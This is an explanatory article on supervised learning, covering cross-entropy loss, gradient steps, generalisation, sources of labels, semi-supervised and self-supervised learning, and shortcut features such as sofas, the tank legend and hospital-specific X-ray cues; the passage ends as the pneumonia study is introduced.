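# Supervised learning from labelled outcomes, and what goes wrong when the target is poorly defined

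## How a model learns from labelled examples

Supervised learning is a method of building a computer program that predicts an answer, such as whether a photograph shows a cat, by fitting the program to past examples that include the answer. "Supervised" means only that the examples include answers, as Hardt and Recht explain in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021); nobody oversees the training. People use the method to filter spam, identify the language of a text and tell electrons from protons in particle detector data. According to *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it produced the first significant successes of artificial intelligence after 2010, before attention moved to generative systems that learn largely from unlabelled data.

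The idea is much older than computers. In the 1690s the astronomer Edmund Halley obtained records of births and deaths that a pastor, Caspar Neumann, had kept in the town of Breslau, and used them to estimate how many people of each age were alive there. His table has 445 people aged 40 and 436 aged 41, so the chance that a 40-year-old would die within the year was about 2%. Halley used odds of this kind to price annuities, which the English king was then selling at the same price to young and old. Hardt and Recht conclude that prediction requires no physics, since Halley relied on a pattern in the records and had no theory of why people die.

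In 1957 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised a machine that applied the same approach to images. The Perceptron took readings from 400 light sensors in a 20-by-20 grid, multiplied each reading by a coefficient, and added the results. It put the image in one class if the total was positive and in the other if it was not. Each time it misclassified an example, it adjusted the coefficients slightly. Today's systems have far more coefficients and combine them in more elaborate ways, but they learn by a similar procedure.

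### One classifier, from photographs to numbers

Suppose a company wants a program that sorts photographs into "cat" and "no cat". Its engineers could try writing rules by hand, as people do for some text problems. *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of a rule that marks a text as positive if it contains "love" without "don't" in front, and warns that such rules are fragile as situations and data change. Rules for photographs are even harder to write, because nobody can specify which arrangements of coloured dots make a cat. But most people can tell whether a photograph contains a cat, and supervised learning only requires them to make that judgement.

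Each photograph is an *input*, which the program receives as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 180 by 180 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, or 97,200 numbers. The *label* is the answer recorded with a training example, which is 1 for "cat" and 0 for "no cat" here. *Image classification*, a chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*, works through an example with 2,000 training pictures of this size, each labelled by the name of its folder. Half the pictures show cats and half show dogs, so "no cat" always means a dog in that data.

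The *model* is a formula that turns an input into a prediction. It contains adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, and the textbook's model has 1,569,089 of them. They combine the pixel values, layer by layer, into a single score z, which can be any number at all. A last function then squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The output p is the predicted probability that the label is "cat". A score of 0 gives p = 0.5, and a score of 2.2 gives p = 0.9. Before training, the parameters have small random values, so p is useless as a prediction.

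### The loss and the correction

Training needs a number that says how far a prediction is from the label. This number is the *loss*, and the usual choice for yes-or-no questions is the *cross-entropy*:

loss = −[y ln(p) + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here y is the label and ln is the natural logarithm. One of the two terms is always zero. For a photograph labelled "cat", y is 1, so the loss is −ln(p). A prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, and a prediction of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.609, about fifteen times as much.

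| Prediction for a photo labelled "cat" | Loss | Error signal (prediction minus label) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | −0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | −0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.609 | −0.8 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | −0.99 |

As the prediction for a "cat" photo approaches 0, the loss grows without limit, so one very confident mistake can outweigh many good predictions.

Cross-entropy is easier to minimize than the number of mistakes because it changes smoothly with every small change in a parameter. A tiny change in one parameter hardly ever flips a prediction from wrong to right, so the number of mistakes usually stays the same and doesn't show which way to adjust the parameter. Hardt and Recht add that finding the parameters with the fewest mistakes is computationally intractable in general, even for models that only draw a straight boundary between two classes.

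That smoothness makes the *gradient* useful. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. A *gradient step* moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

new value = old value − learning rate × slope

The learning rate is a small number that the engineers choose. If it is too large, the steps overshoot, and if it is too small, training takes too long.

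In logistic regression, the simplest model of this family, the score is a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant, and the slope for each weight is (p − y) times the input number it multiplies. The factor p − y is the error signal in the table. It is −0.1 for the prediction of 0.9 and −0.8 for the prediction of 0.2, so the worse prediction gets a correction eight times as large. Both values are negative, which means that the loss falls as the score rises, so the step raises the score of a "cat" photo. In a network with many layers, an algorithm called backpropagation starts from the same error signal at the output and calculates the slope for every parameter in the network.

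Jurafsky and Martin work through one such step for a film review with 3 positive words, 2 negative words and the label "positive". Both weights and the constant start at 0, so p is 0.5 and the error signal is −0.5. The slopes are −1.5 for the weight on positive words, −1.0 for the weight on negative words and −0.5 for the constant. With a learning rate of 0.1, these three values become 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The same review now gets a score of 0.15 × 3 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.05 = 0.7, which raises p to 0.67 and lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.40.

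The step also raised the weight on negative words, which is wrong for reviews in general. A single example cannot separate what made the review positive from whatever else was in it. Other examples with many negative words and the label "negative" are needed to push that weight below zero. Training therefore repeats the step many times, usually averaging the slopes over a small random batch of examples. In the cats-and-dogs case, it goes through the 2,000 photographs fifty times.

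### Old photographs and new ones

All this lowers the average loss on the training set, which statisticians call the *empirical risk*. With n training examples,

empirical risk = (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example n) / n

The company cares about something else, the photographs its users will take next month. The *true risk* is the expected loss on a new example from the same source. Nobody can compute it exactly, because nobody has all the photographs that the source could produce. Hardt and Recht relate the two quantities by an identity:

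true risk = empirical risk + (true risk − empirical risk)

This equation is trivial algebra, but it separates fitting the training examples from *generalisation*, which means performing well on examples not seen in training. Gradient steps reduce the first term. The term in brackets is the *generalisation gap*, which a gradient step neither measures nor is designed to reduce.

Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, state that a sufficiently flexible model can reduce the empirical risk to zero while the true risk stays large. This is called *overfitting*. For example, a program that stores every training photograph with its label, and answers "no cat" to any other picture, has zero training loss but misses every cat in new photographs.

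The cats-and-dogs model shows a milder case. Its accuracy climbed to nearly 100% on the training photographs but peaked at around 80% on 1,000 photographs kept aside. Its loss on those 1,000 stopped improving after 10 of the 50 passes. Adding variety to the training data with randomly flipped, rotated and zoomed copies of the pictures, along with a further measure against overfitting, raised accuracy on new photographs to 83.9%. A model already trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.4 million labelled images that includes many cats and dogs, reached 98.5% after some further training on this task.

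A small gap does not prove that a model is good either, since a model that outputs the same number for every photograph has almost no gap but is useless. A perfect fit to the training data is not always a bad sign. Duarte and colleagues describe very large networks that fit every training example exactly and still predict new ones well. Researchers attribute this partly to how gradient steps select among the many parameter settings that fit, but the explanation is incomplete.

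Engineers therefore measure generalisation by dividing the labelled examples before training. They use the *training data* to compute the gradient steps, a validation set to guide choices such as when to stop, and the *test data* only at the end. The version of the cats-and-dogs model saved before overfitting began classified 78.6% of 2,000 test photographs correctly. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls the split into training and test sets the "one simple trick" that the field depends on. When many teams compete on the same test set, however, a high score on it can become the goal itself.

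Some theory also supports the hope that fitting old examples helps with new ones. In 1974, Vapnik and Chervonenkis published a proof that bounds the Perceptron's chance of making a mistake on a new example. After training on n examples, that chance is at most the expected limit on the number of corrections needed to fit n + 1 examples, divided by n + 1. If 20 corrections always suffice for 2,000 examples, the chance of a mistake on a new one is at most 1%. The proof assumes that a straight boundary separates the two classes perfectly, which is rare in practice. Like most results of this kind, it also assumes that old and new examples come independently from the same source.

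Users can break the second assumption without noticing. A model trained only on photographs of cats and dogs still outputs a number for a photograph of a toaster, and its accuracy on cats and dogs does not help predict that number.

Once the classifier is in use, its parameters normally stay fixed. The program computes p for a new photograph, which has no label, and outputs "cat" if p exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would give fewer false alarms but more missed cats. Somebody has to decide which error is worse, because minimising the cross-entropy does not determine this.

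### What the best possible predictor outputs

Suppose now that the data were unlimited and the model flexible enough to represent any rule. Take a group of photographs that are identical as far as the input goes, say the same blurred shape on a dark lawn, and suppose that 70% of them carry the label "cat". If the model outputs p for all of them, its average loss on the group is

−0.7 ln(p) − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

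At p = 0.9 this comes to 0.765, at p = 0.5 to 0.693 and at p = 0.7 to 0.611. The slope of the expression is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = 0.7, so no other output does better. Duarte and colleagues give the general result that, under cross-entropy, the predictor with the lowest true risk outputs the probability of the label given the input, written P(y = 1 | x).

That probability applies to data with the same mix of classes as the training set. Engineers often train on equal numbers of each class, as in the cats-and-dogs example, but only one in a hundred photographs in the users' albums might show a cat. An output of 0.9 from a model trained on balanced classes means that pictures like this one are nine times as common among photographs of cats as among the rest. Among 10,000 photographs from the albums, there might be 9 such pictures with a cat and 99 without, so the probability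 that this one shows a cat is about 8%. Engineers can make this correction if they know the proportion of cats in both the training set and the albums, provided that photographs with cats look the same in both collections, and so do photographs without them.

The result about the best predictor concerns correlation, not causes. P(y = 1 | x) is the share of inputs like this one that carry this label, the same kind of number as Halley's 2%. A falling barometer predicts rain, so a model trained on barometer readings will do well, but forcing the needle up does not keep the rain away. Hardt and Recht write that causal conclusions always need judgments about the problem that the data alone cannot verify. The formula also leaves out the purpose of the prediction, such as the company's reason for wanting a cat detector.

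### Where the labels come from

Particle physicists sometimes use a simulator to generate examples whose correct labels are known in advance. Most other projects get their labels from one of three sources.

Some labels record an annotator's judgment, as when a person looks at a photograph and chooses "cat". The ImageNet dataset, which drove much of the progress in image recognition during the 2010s, pairs each image with a noun for the object in it.

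A recorded event can also serve as the label. A website logs whether a visitor clicked, and a parish register or hospital database records who died. Such labels often take little extra work to collect because someone already keeps the records for other reasons.

The third source is a person's choice between two outputs, such as two draft answers to the same question. A common training method scores each answer and passes the difference between the scores through the same squeezing function as before, so a lead of 1 becomes a predicted 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring answer. The loss is again cross-entropy, with the person's choice as the label.

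Whatever its source, the label can differ from the *intended target*, which is what the people building the system want predicted or achieved, whether or not anyone has recorded it. For the cat classifier the two are close, because the company wants to know whether there is a cat in the picture and the label is an annotator's answer to that question, though the answer can be wrong. The two may differ more when the label is a click, since a publisher may want to know whether readers found an article worth their time, and readers click before they have read it. The loss and the score on the test data both compare the prediction with the label, not with the intended target, so a model can pass every test in this section and still fail to predict what its builders wanted.

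Two other methods need no annotator to supply the right answer for each example. *Self-supervised learning* hides part of each example and trains the model to predict it from the rest. The best-known case is a language model that predicts the next word of a text. Jurafsky and Martin treat this task as classification, with every word in the vocabulary as a possible class. *Reinforcement learning* trains a model that takes actions, such as moves in a game, and receives a numerical reward depending on how they turn out. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely.

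## What a label adds to raw data

A model can learn without labels by predicting hidden parts of its own examples. The usual argument for paying for labels anyway is that people could group the same raw data in many equally good ways, and labels show which grouping they want. Labels also let training measure the error in each prediction and reduce it. This argument is roughly right, but it depends on conditions that are easy to overlook.

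### One set of photographs, many groupings

A clustering program looks for groups of similar examples. Given the company's photographs from the previous section without their labels, it might separate the cats from the dogs, but it might equally separate indoor pictures from outdoor ones, or close-ups from wide shots. These are all real regularities in the pixels, and nothing in the pixels shows which one the company cares about.

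Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved a precise version of this claim in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They assume that some process creates each image by first picking values for a few underlying factors, such as an object's size and brightness, and then producing the image from those values. The learner sees only the images and tries to recover the factors. Researchers call the learner's description of an image *disentangled* if changing one factor changes only one number in the description.

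The theorem covers any case with two or more independent factors. Infinitely many other sets of factors would produce exactly the same distribution of images, and each factor in those sets depends on every original factor. A learner that has only the images cannot tell which set is the real one.

Two factors that follow the bell curve show why. Let z₁ be size and z₂ brightness, independent of each other, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

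a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The variables a and b are also independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A graphics program could use them as its basic settings and produce the same pictures equally often. Someone who wants two groups could split the pictures at z₁ = 0, into large and small objects, or at a = 0, which mixes size and brightness into a property that has no name. A few pictures labelled "large" and "small" would show that the first split is the one wanted, whereas unlabelled pictures fit both splits equally well, however many there are. The theorem also holds for distributions where this simple rotation fails, such as the uniform distribution.

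The result applies only to learners that make no assumptions about how the images arose. Real images have structure, and a learner whose design happens to suit that structure may still find the right factors. Locatello and colleagues say this too, and add that it requires assumptions about both the model and the data. "Equally good" in the first step of the argument therefore means equally good judged by the data alone.

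The researchers trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images with known factors, using six methods with six settings each and 50 random starting points. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the random start explained the rest. Some models did well, but the researchers found no way to identify them without labels, since every measure of success required the true factors. Reusing the best settings from one image set on another matched or beat a randomly chosen model only 59% of the time. The methods date from 2017 and 2018, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

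### How few labels it takes to name a cluster

Now suppose that the unlabelled data do reveal the right groups. *Semi-supervised learning* combines a small labelled set with a large unlabelled one. Mey and Loog (2020) survey its theory in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*. One classic result, from Castelli and Cover (1995), shows that very little then remains to be learned from the labels.

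In Castelli and Cover's setting, each picture shows a cat with probability η and no cat with probability 1 − η. Cat pictures follow the distribution f₁ and the rest follow f₀, so the unlabelled pictures follow a mixture of the two. Castelli and Cover assume that only one such mixture could have produced the pictures, and that the learner has an unlimited supply of unlabelled ones. The learner then knows both distributions exactly and lacks only a single binary fact, which of the two describes cats.

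Labels supply that fact quickly. After n labels, the excess error, meaning the error beyond that of the best possible classifier, is roughly Rⁿ, where

R = 2√(η(1 − η)) × ∫ √(f₁(x) f₀(x)) dx

R lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the clusters overlap less. Each additional label multiplies the excess error by about R, so the excess error falls exponentially.

A majority vote shows the same effect with simpler arithmetic. Suppose each label names its cluster correctly 90% of the time, the mistakes are independent, and the cluster takes the name with the most votes.

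| Labels from the cluster | Chance that the vote gives the wrong name |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% |
| 7 | 0.27% |
| 9 | 0.09% |

Each additional pair of labels cuts the chance of a wrong name to about a third, so going from five labels to nine reduces it about tenfold. Without strong assumptions about the data, Mey and Loog explain, the excess error normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as many labels.

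Mey and Loog also give a thought experiment in which the number of labels saved by using unlabelled data has no upper limit. Two classes lie on two spheres, one inside the other, in a space with many dimensions. A learner that has found the spheres from unlabelled data needs one label for each, while a learner without unlabelled data needs more labels as the number of dimensions grows.

All of this depends on the *cluster assumption*, which in its simplest form holds that the examples in a cluster mostly belong to one class. The more mixed the clusters are, the more labels are needed to name them reliably. If each label has only a 55% chance of naming its cluster correctly, nine labels still produce the wrong name in 38% of cases, and reducing that to 0.9% takes more than 500 labels. Labelling errors also need to be independent. If a shared misconception leads annotators to mislabel most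 of a cluster, extra labels only make the wrong name more certain.

The supply of unlabelled data is also a constraint. In Rigollet's 2007 analysis of cluster votes, described in the survey, uncertainty about where the clusters lie shrinks much more slowly than uncertainty about their labels. The number of unlabelled examples must grow exponentially with the number of labelled ones to keep the exponential rate.

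### When unlabelled data do not help, or do harm

Suppose the photographs fall into two equally large clusters, indoor and outdoor, and that 60% of the indoor pictures and 40% of the outdoor ones show cats. If each cluster is labelled by majority vote, every indoor picture is labelled "cat" and every outdoor picture "no cat". These labels are right 60% of the time, and collecting more labels for the vote doesn't improve that. The cats-and-dogs classifier in the previous section reached about 80% from 2,000 labelled pictures alone, so a company that relied on the clusters would have done better to ignore its unlabelled photographs.

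Researchers have looked for methods that rule out this kind of loss, with limited success. Mey and Loog describe a proof by Krijthe and Loog that, for a broad family of classifiers and under mild conditions, there is always some labelling of the unlabelled examples that makes the semi-supervised version worse than the supervised one. Li and Zhou devised a method that is never less accurate than its supervised counterpart on the unlabelled examples, but the guarantee holds only if the true labelling is among the few candidates the method considers, which assumes a good part of what the user wants to find out.

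A more practical safeguard is to use labels to decide how far to trust the unlabelled data. Azizyan and colleagues, whose work the survey also covers, built a method with an adjustable setting for how much it relies on unlabelled data, including not at all. They choose the setting by its performance on a separate labelled set, and the error added by having to choose shrinks quickly as that set grows.

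In other cases unlabelled data are merely useless. Liang, Mukherjee and West (2007), in *The Use of Unlabeled Data in Predictive Modeling*, explain why with a short argument from probability theory. Split a model of the world into two parts. One part, with parameters θ, describes which inputs are common. The other, with parameters φ, describes which label goes with each input. Unlabelled examples provide information about θ only. If θ and φ are independent in the modeller's prior beliefs, then

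p(φ, θ | all data) = p(φ | labelled data) × p(θ | all inputs)

The factor that contains φ does not include the unlabelled inputs, so they cannot change the prediction for a new input. They matter when the two parts are linked, as in the mixture of cats and other pictures, where the same two distributions determine both which pictures are common and how likely each one is to show a cat.

The direction of cause and effect gives a clue to whether unlabelled inputs will help. Mey and Loog report an argument by Schölkopf and colleagues that unlabelled inputs can help when the label causes the input, as an illness causes symptoms. Patients with the same illness tend to have similar symptoms, so clusters of symptoms may correspond to illnesses. Photographs also fit this case, because the animal in front of the camera determines what the picture shows. When the inputs cause the label, as smoking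 causes lung disease, we cannot learn how often smokers fall ill from how many people smoke. Unlabelled data can still be of some use here, because it shows which inputs are common, and a model with limited flexibility does better if it focuses on those.

Sometimes even unlimited unlabelled data can't show which practical decision is right. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) studies a "student" model that learns from several weak supervisors, which are cheap sources of imperfect labels such as small models or hand-written rules. Engineers have to decide how much weight to give each supervisor. Li and Cai construct two worlds with identical inputs and identical supervisors that differ only in the correct answers. In one world the best weights are 5/8 for the first supervisor and 3/8 for the second, and in the other they are reversed. Training on the first supervisor's labels produces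 a student that is worse than that supervisor in one world and better in the other.

Without correct labels, no procedure can distinguish these worlds, and any rule for judging whether training on a supervisor helps will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. A limited number of correct labels solves this problem. With m supervisors, the choice of weights has at most m − 1 free directions, and the number of labels needed depends on those directions, not on the size of the student. The proofs cover only students that learn linearly from their labels, so they don't apply to fully training a neural network.

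### The cat detector that nobody trained

*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2012) describes a well-known experiment in which a network seems to discover cats by itself. The network had a billion parameters and was trained on one unlabelled frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. It turned each frame into a set of internal signals and then reconstructed the frame from those signals. Its loss was the squared difference between the reconstruction and the original, plus a penalty that kept most signals weak. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores.

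The researchers then checked whether any single unit in the network, meaning one of its internal signals, responded to cats. They assembled 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 other pictures. For each unit they tried 20 thresholds, classified a picture as a cat if the unit's signal was above the threshold, and kept the best accuracy. The best unit reached about 75% (74.8% in their text, 74.6% in one of their tables). Always answering "no cat" would score 64.8%, and the best unit in the same network before training scored 66.0%.

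Human faces gave a stronger result, with 81.7% for the best unit against the same 64.8%. As a control, Le and colleagues removed every training frame in which a standard program detected a face and retrained the network. The best face unit then fell to 72.5%, so the original result depended partly on what the network had learned about faces from the frames, not only on its design.

This is evidence against the unqualified version of the argument's first step. A network of this design does not treat all groupings alike, and some of the groupings it finds in ordinary video match categories that people use. But the match is rough. The cat unit's accuracy was ten percentage points higher than always giving the same answer would achieve. The researchers also needed 28,409 labelled pictures to find that unit, because nothing in the network distinguished it from the others. They chose the unit and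 its threshold using the same pictures on which they reported its accuracy, so the 75% slightly overstates how accurate it is.

In the same paper, Le and colleagues used labels to train their network to sort ImageNet pictures into about 22,000 categories. It got 13.6% right when it started from random parameters, and 15.8% when it started from parameters learned from unlabelled YouTube and ImageNet pictures. With about 10,000 categories, the figures were 16.1% and 19.2%. The unlabelled data improved accuracy by about 16% and 19% in relative terms, but the network reached most of that accuracy by training on labelled pictures alone.

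### An error that measures the right thing

In the same year, a University of Toronto network now known as AlexNet showed how much a network could learn from labelled pictures alone. According to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, it learned from about 1.2 million ImageNet pictures in 1,000 classes, labelled by crowd workers who made some mistakes. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards. On test pictures, its first answer was wrong 37.5% of the time, and the correct label was missing from its five best answers 17.0% of the time. (The conference abstract gives 39.7% and 18.9%.) A variant won that year's ImageNet contest with a five-answer error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

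Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be wrong 99.9% of the time, so AlexNet improved on guessing by far more than the cat unit did. This is not a controlled comparison, however, because the networks had different designs and the YouTube network was not trained to recognise cats.

The contrast does help with the third step of the argument, that labels give each attempt an error to reduce. The YouTube network also had an error to reduce, the difference between its reconstruction and the frame, so labels are not the only source of an error signal. Labels change what the error measures. A reconstruction error counts every pixel, so a large sofa matters more than the small cat sitting on it. AlexNet's loss depends only on the probability it gives to the correct class, so representing the sofa accurately lowers the loss only if it helps the network identify the animal.

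Labels also let engineers train the network to ignore certain differences. AlexNet's designers cut many slightly shifted pieces from each picture and added mirror images, which enlarged the training set by a factor of 2,048. Every copy kept the original label, because a picture of a cat still shows a cat after it is shifted or mirrored. Without these copies, the network overfitted badly. The pictures alone do not establish that position is irrelevant, and position would matter if the program had to report where the cat is.

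In a prologue to a 2017 reprint of their paper, AlexNet's designers explain why similar networks had disappointed people in the 1980s. Many researchers had concluded that training deep networks from random parameters was too hard, but the designers argue that the networks had needed far more labelled data and computation.

### Ten bits against a million

The AlexNet paper also estimates how much information each label provides. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one of 1,000 equally common classes takes log₂(1000), or about 10 bits. The 1.2 million training labels therefore supplied at most 12 million bits, or a fifth of a bit for each of the network's 60 million parameters. The paper gives this as a reason why the network overfitted without special measures.

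Each picture contains far more information than its label. AlexNet's designers scaled the pictures to 256 by 256 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. At 8 bits per value, that makes about 1.6 million bits per picture, or roughly 160,000 times as much as the label. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the true information content is much lower, but even a hundredth of the raw figure would be 16,000 bits.

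Ten bits is also the maximum. A label that the model already predicts with 90% confidence adds only 0.15 bits. This is the loss of 0.105 from the previous section converted to bits, since cross-entropy measures how surprising the label was. A "cat" or "no cat" label carries at most 1 bit, or about half a bit if one label in ten is wrong at random.

A bit count doesn't show how much of the information is relevant. Most of the 1.6 million bits in a photograph concern lighting, background and the exact position of each hair. The nine labels in the vote above carry fewer than 5 bits together, yet they name a cluster almost without error, because the clusters had already been found from unlabelled data. AlexNet had no clusters to start from, so its labels had to shape every layer of the network, and 12 million bits were barely enough even with the extra copies and a design that suits images.

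If a network had to predict part of a picture instead of its class, each example could supply thousands of bits of information.

### Labels that mean very little

Labels may matter less for their meaning than the argument so far implies. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove that an ordinary classifier can recover the underlying factors of its data almost as a by-product. Like Locatello and colleagues, they assume that a few factors z generate each example. They then add several conditions:

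- The values of z lie on a sphere, and each class has a centre there.
- Examples of a class scatter evenly around its centre, and equally tightly in every class.
- There are enough classes, with centres spread out in all directions.
- Different factor values always produce different examples.
- Training reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy.

Under these conditions, the network's internal description of an example is a linear transformation of the true factors. Each number in the description is a weighted sum of the factors, and each factor is a weighted sum of those numbers.

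The reason follows from the result in the previous section that the best predictor outputs the true probability of each label. If the classes are equally common, the scattering assumption gives, for any two classes c and d with centres v_c and v_d,

ln [P(c | x) / P(d | x)] = κ (v_c − v_d) · z

where κ measures how tightly examples gather around their centres. The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the factors. The network computes its own version of the left-hand side as a weighted sum of the numbers in its last internal layer. If the two agree for enough classes in enough directions, those internal numbers have to be a linear function of z.

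The proof does not depend on what the classes mean to people. Reizinger and colleagues first prove a version in which each training example's label is its position in the list, shared only with altered copies of that example. A network trained to predict these labels also recovers the factors up to a linear transformation. Ordinary classification is the special case in which examples of the same class share a label.

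Labels that mean little still have to be tied to the clusters rather than assigned at random. If someone labelled each photograph "cat" or "no cat" by tossing a coin, each label would have a probability of one half for every photograph, and looking at the picture would not improve the prediction.

In simulations that satisfied the assumptions, a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the true factors when there were five factors and 100 classes. That share fell to 82% with 20 factors and to 66% with very tightly packed classes. Meaningful class labels gave better results than serial numbers in all but one of the settings.

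Reizinger and colleagues trained a network to name the shape of an object in computer-generated images, then tried to estimate the object's size from the network, although size was not in the labels. The correlation between the true size and the estimate was 0.99, compared with 0.21 for estimates from the raw pixels. The evidence from real photographs is weaker. Linear readouts from networks trained on ImageNet detected most of the properties that human annotators had marked better than chance, but some of these, such as whether a picture was unusually dark, could also be detected from the raw pixels or an untrained network.

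This result is compatible with the theorem that unlabelled data cannot identify the factors, partly because labels add the missing information by showing which examples belong together. The result also meets a weaker standard, since a linear transformation can still mix the factors, as a and b mixed size and brightness in the earlier example. The network contains the information needed to recover size, but someone who wants size in particular still needs a few examples labelled with their size to find the right weighted sum.

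The assumptions also limit what the theorem can explain, because they guarantee that every factor affects the probability of some class. In practice, a factor may not affect any label, and then the loss doesn't force the network to keep it.

### If self-supervision does most of the learning

The most serious objection to this argument is that it is out of date. Language models learn grammar, facts and much of their skill by predicting the next word of ordinary text, before any annotator judges their answers. Large vision networks also now often learn first from pictures without human labels. On this view, AlexNet belongs to a period when computers were too slow and methods too crude to learn from raw data, and human labels now only refine what a model has already learned.

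The count of bits supports the objection. If a model's vocabulary has 50,000 words, each next word can supply up to 15.6 bits, more than an ImageNet label. Predictable words supply far less, but every page has hundreds of words that serve as labels at no annotation cost, and no annotation budget could match the total from a large collection of text.

Self-supervised learning keeps the mechanism of supervised learning. The hidden word is the label, and training uses the same loss and the same gradient steps as for "cat" and "no cat". In their proof, Reizinger and colleagues treat supervised classification as a special case of one self-supervised method. The success of self-supervision is therefore good evidence that a clear answer and an error for every attempt are valuable, and evidence that people don't need to write the answers.

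That reply is not enough on its own, because it defends labels by broadening the meaning of the word. People who ask whether labels still matter usually mean human labels, and the objection is largely right about those, since models no longer learn most of what they know from them.

Labels still decide which part of what a model has learned from raw data it uses. The next word of a web page is a precise target, but hardly anyone wants a program that only continues web pages. A model that predicts text well must be able to continue both careful explanations and confident falsehoods, because the web contains both. Training on examples of good answers, and on people's choices between two answers, favours some of these abilities over others. The cat unit was an early and much simpler case. The unit already responded to cat faces, and labelled pictures let the researchers find it.

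People also make choices that act like labels before any training starts. Le and colleagues point out that an earlier network had learned to detect faces from unlabelled pictures, but the pictures were all aligned and came from a single category that people had selected. The serial-number method relies on engineers to choose alterations that leave the subject of a picture unchanged. If they count a recoloured picture as the same example, training pushes the network to ignore colour, which is reasonable for recognising cats but not for judging whether fruit is ripe.

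## When the correlation found is not the one intended

A label records the right answer for an example, but not which feature of the example makes it right. A model can lower its loss by using any feature that helps predict the label. Training can therefore produce a model that relies on a feature its builders did not intend it to use, even when every label is correct.

Suppose the company collects 500 photographs of cats and 500 without cats. Its customers mostly photograph their cats at home, so 475 of the cat pictures also show a sofa, compared with 25 of the others. A program that answers "cat" whenever it finds a sofa gets 475 pictures right in each group, an accuracy of 95%. An animal shelter then runs the program on equal numbers of pictures with and without cats, where sofas are equally common in both groups. The program now answers "cat" for the same share of each group, so its accuracy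 is 50%, no better than chance.

The sofa is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the one people meant the model to use. Researchers call its link with the label a *spurious correlation*.

Gradient descent can reduce the loss substantially by training the network to detect sofas. A model that outputs 0.95 for pictures with a sofa and 0.05 for the rest has an average loss of 0.199, compared with 0.693 for a model that always outputs 0.5. At that point, each of the 950 typical pictures has an error signal of only 0.05 in size. The 50 exceptions, which are cats without sofas and sofas without cats, each have an error signal of 0.95 and together contribute half of the total. Further training may teach the network what cats look like, but a large network can also memorise the 50 pictures.

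A model that has learned to recognise cats may still rely on the sofa. Suppose it also detects pointed ears, and that this clue is right 90% of the time in both groups, with errors unrelated to the sofa. The best predictor adds the evidence from the two clues, ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the sofa and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for the ears. A picture with pointed ears but no sofa scores 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74, so p is about 0.32 and the answer is "no cat". If the ear clue were right 98% of the time, the score would be 3.89 − 2.94 = 0.95 and p would be 0.72. Shortcuts therefore do the most damage when the intended feature is hard to detect, as with a faint sign of disease in an X-ray.

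### Why an ordinary test misses it

Testing on new examples from the same source reveals overfitting but not a shortcut. The sofa detector still scores about 95% on next month's pictures from the same customers, because those customers still own sofas. When engineers split one collection at random into training and test data, both parts contain the same correlation.

A shortcut also differs from a causal feature. The cat causes the ears in the picture, while the sofa is there because of where people photograph cats. Without the sofa, the picture would still show a cat. A non-causal feature can still be useful, as a falling barometer is for forecasting rain, but only where the correlation still holds.

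### The tank detector

Textbooks and lectures often illustrate the problem with a story about the US Army. In the story, researchers trained a network to find tanks hidden among trees, and it classified every photograph they had held back correctly. It then failed on the Army's own pictures because it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The photographer had taken the researchers' tank pictures on cloudy days and their pictures of empty forest on sunny days.

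A neural network trained to detect tanks in photographs is said to have learned some other difference between the photographs instead, but this may never have happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions of the story printed since 1992, found no original source for any of them. The versions also contradict one another. In some, the tanks were photographed on sunny days, and in others the photographs differed in the time of day or in how a laboratory developed the film.

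The essay traces the story to a question from the audience. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in 2013 that he had attended a talk on tank recognition in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier and suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone confirmed this. A real tank-recognition project from those years, which Kanal and Randall described in 1964, removed overall brightness from its images. Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports.

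A newer story, about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, comes from a real experiment that people often misremember. The researchers trained the classifier badly on purpose, to see whether people would notice.

### X-rays that identify the hospital

Medicine has better-documented cases. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. It measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

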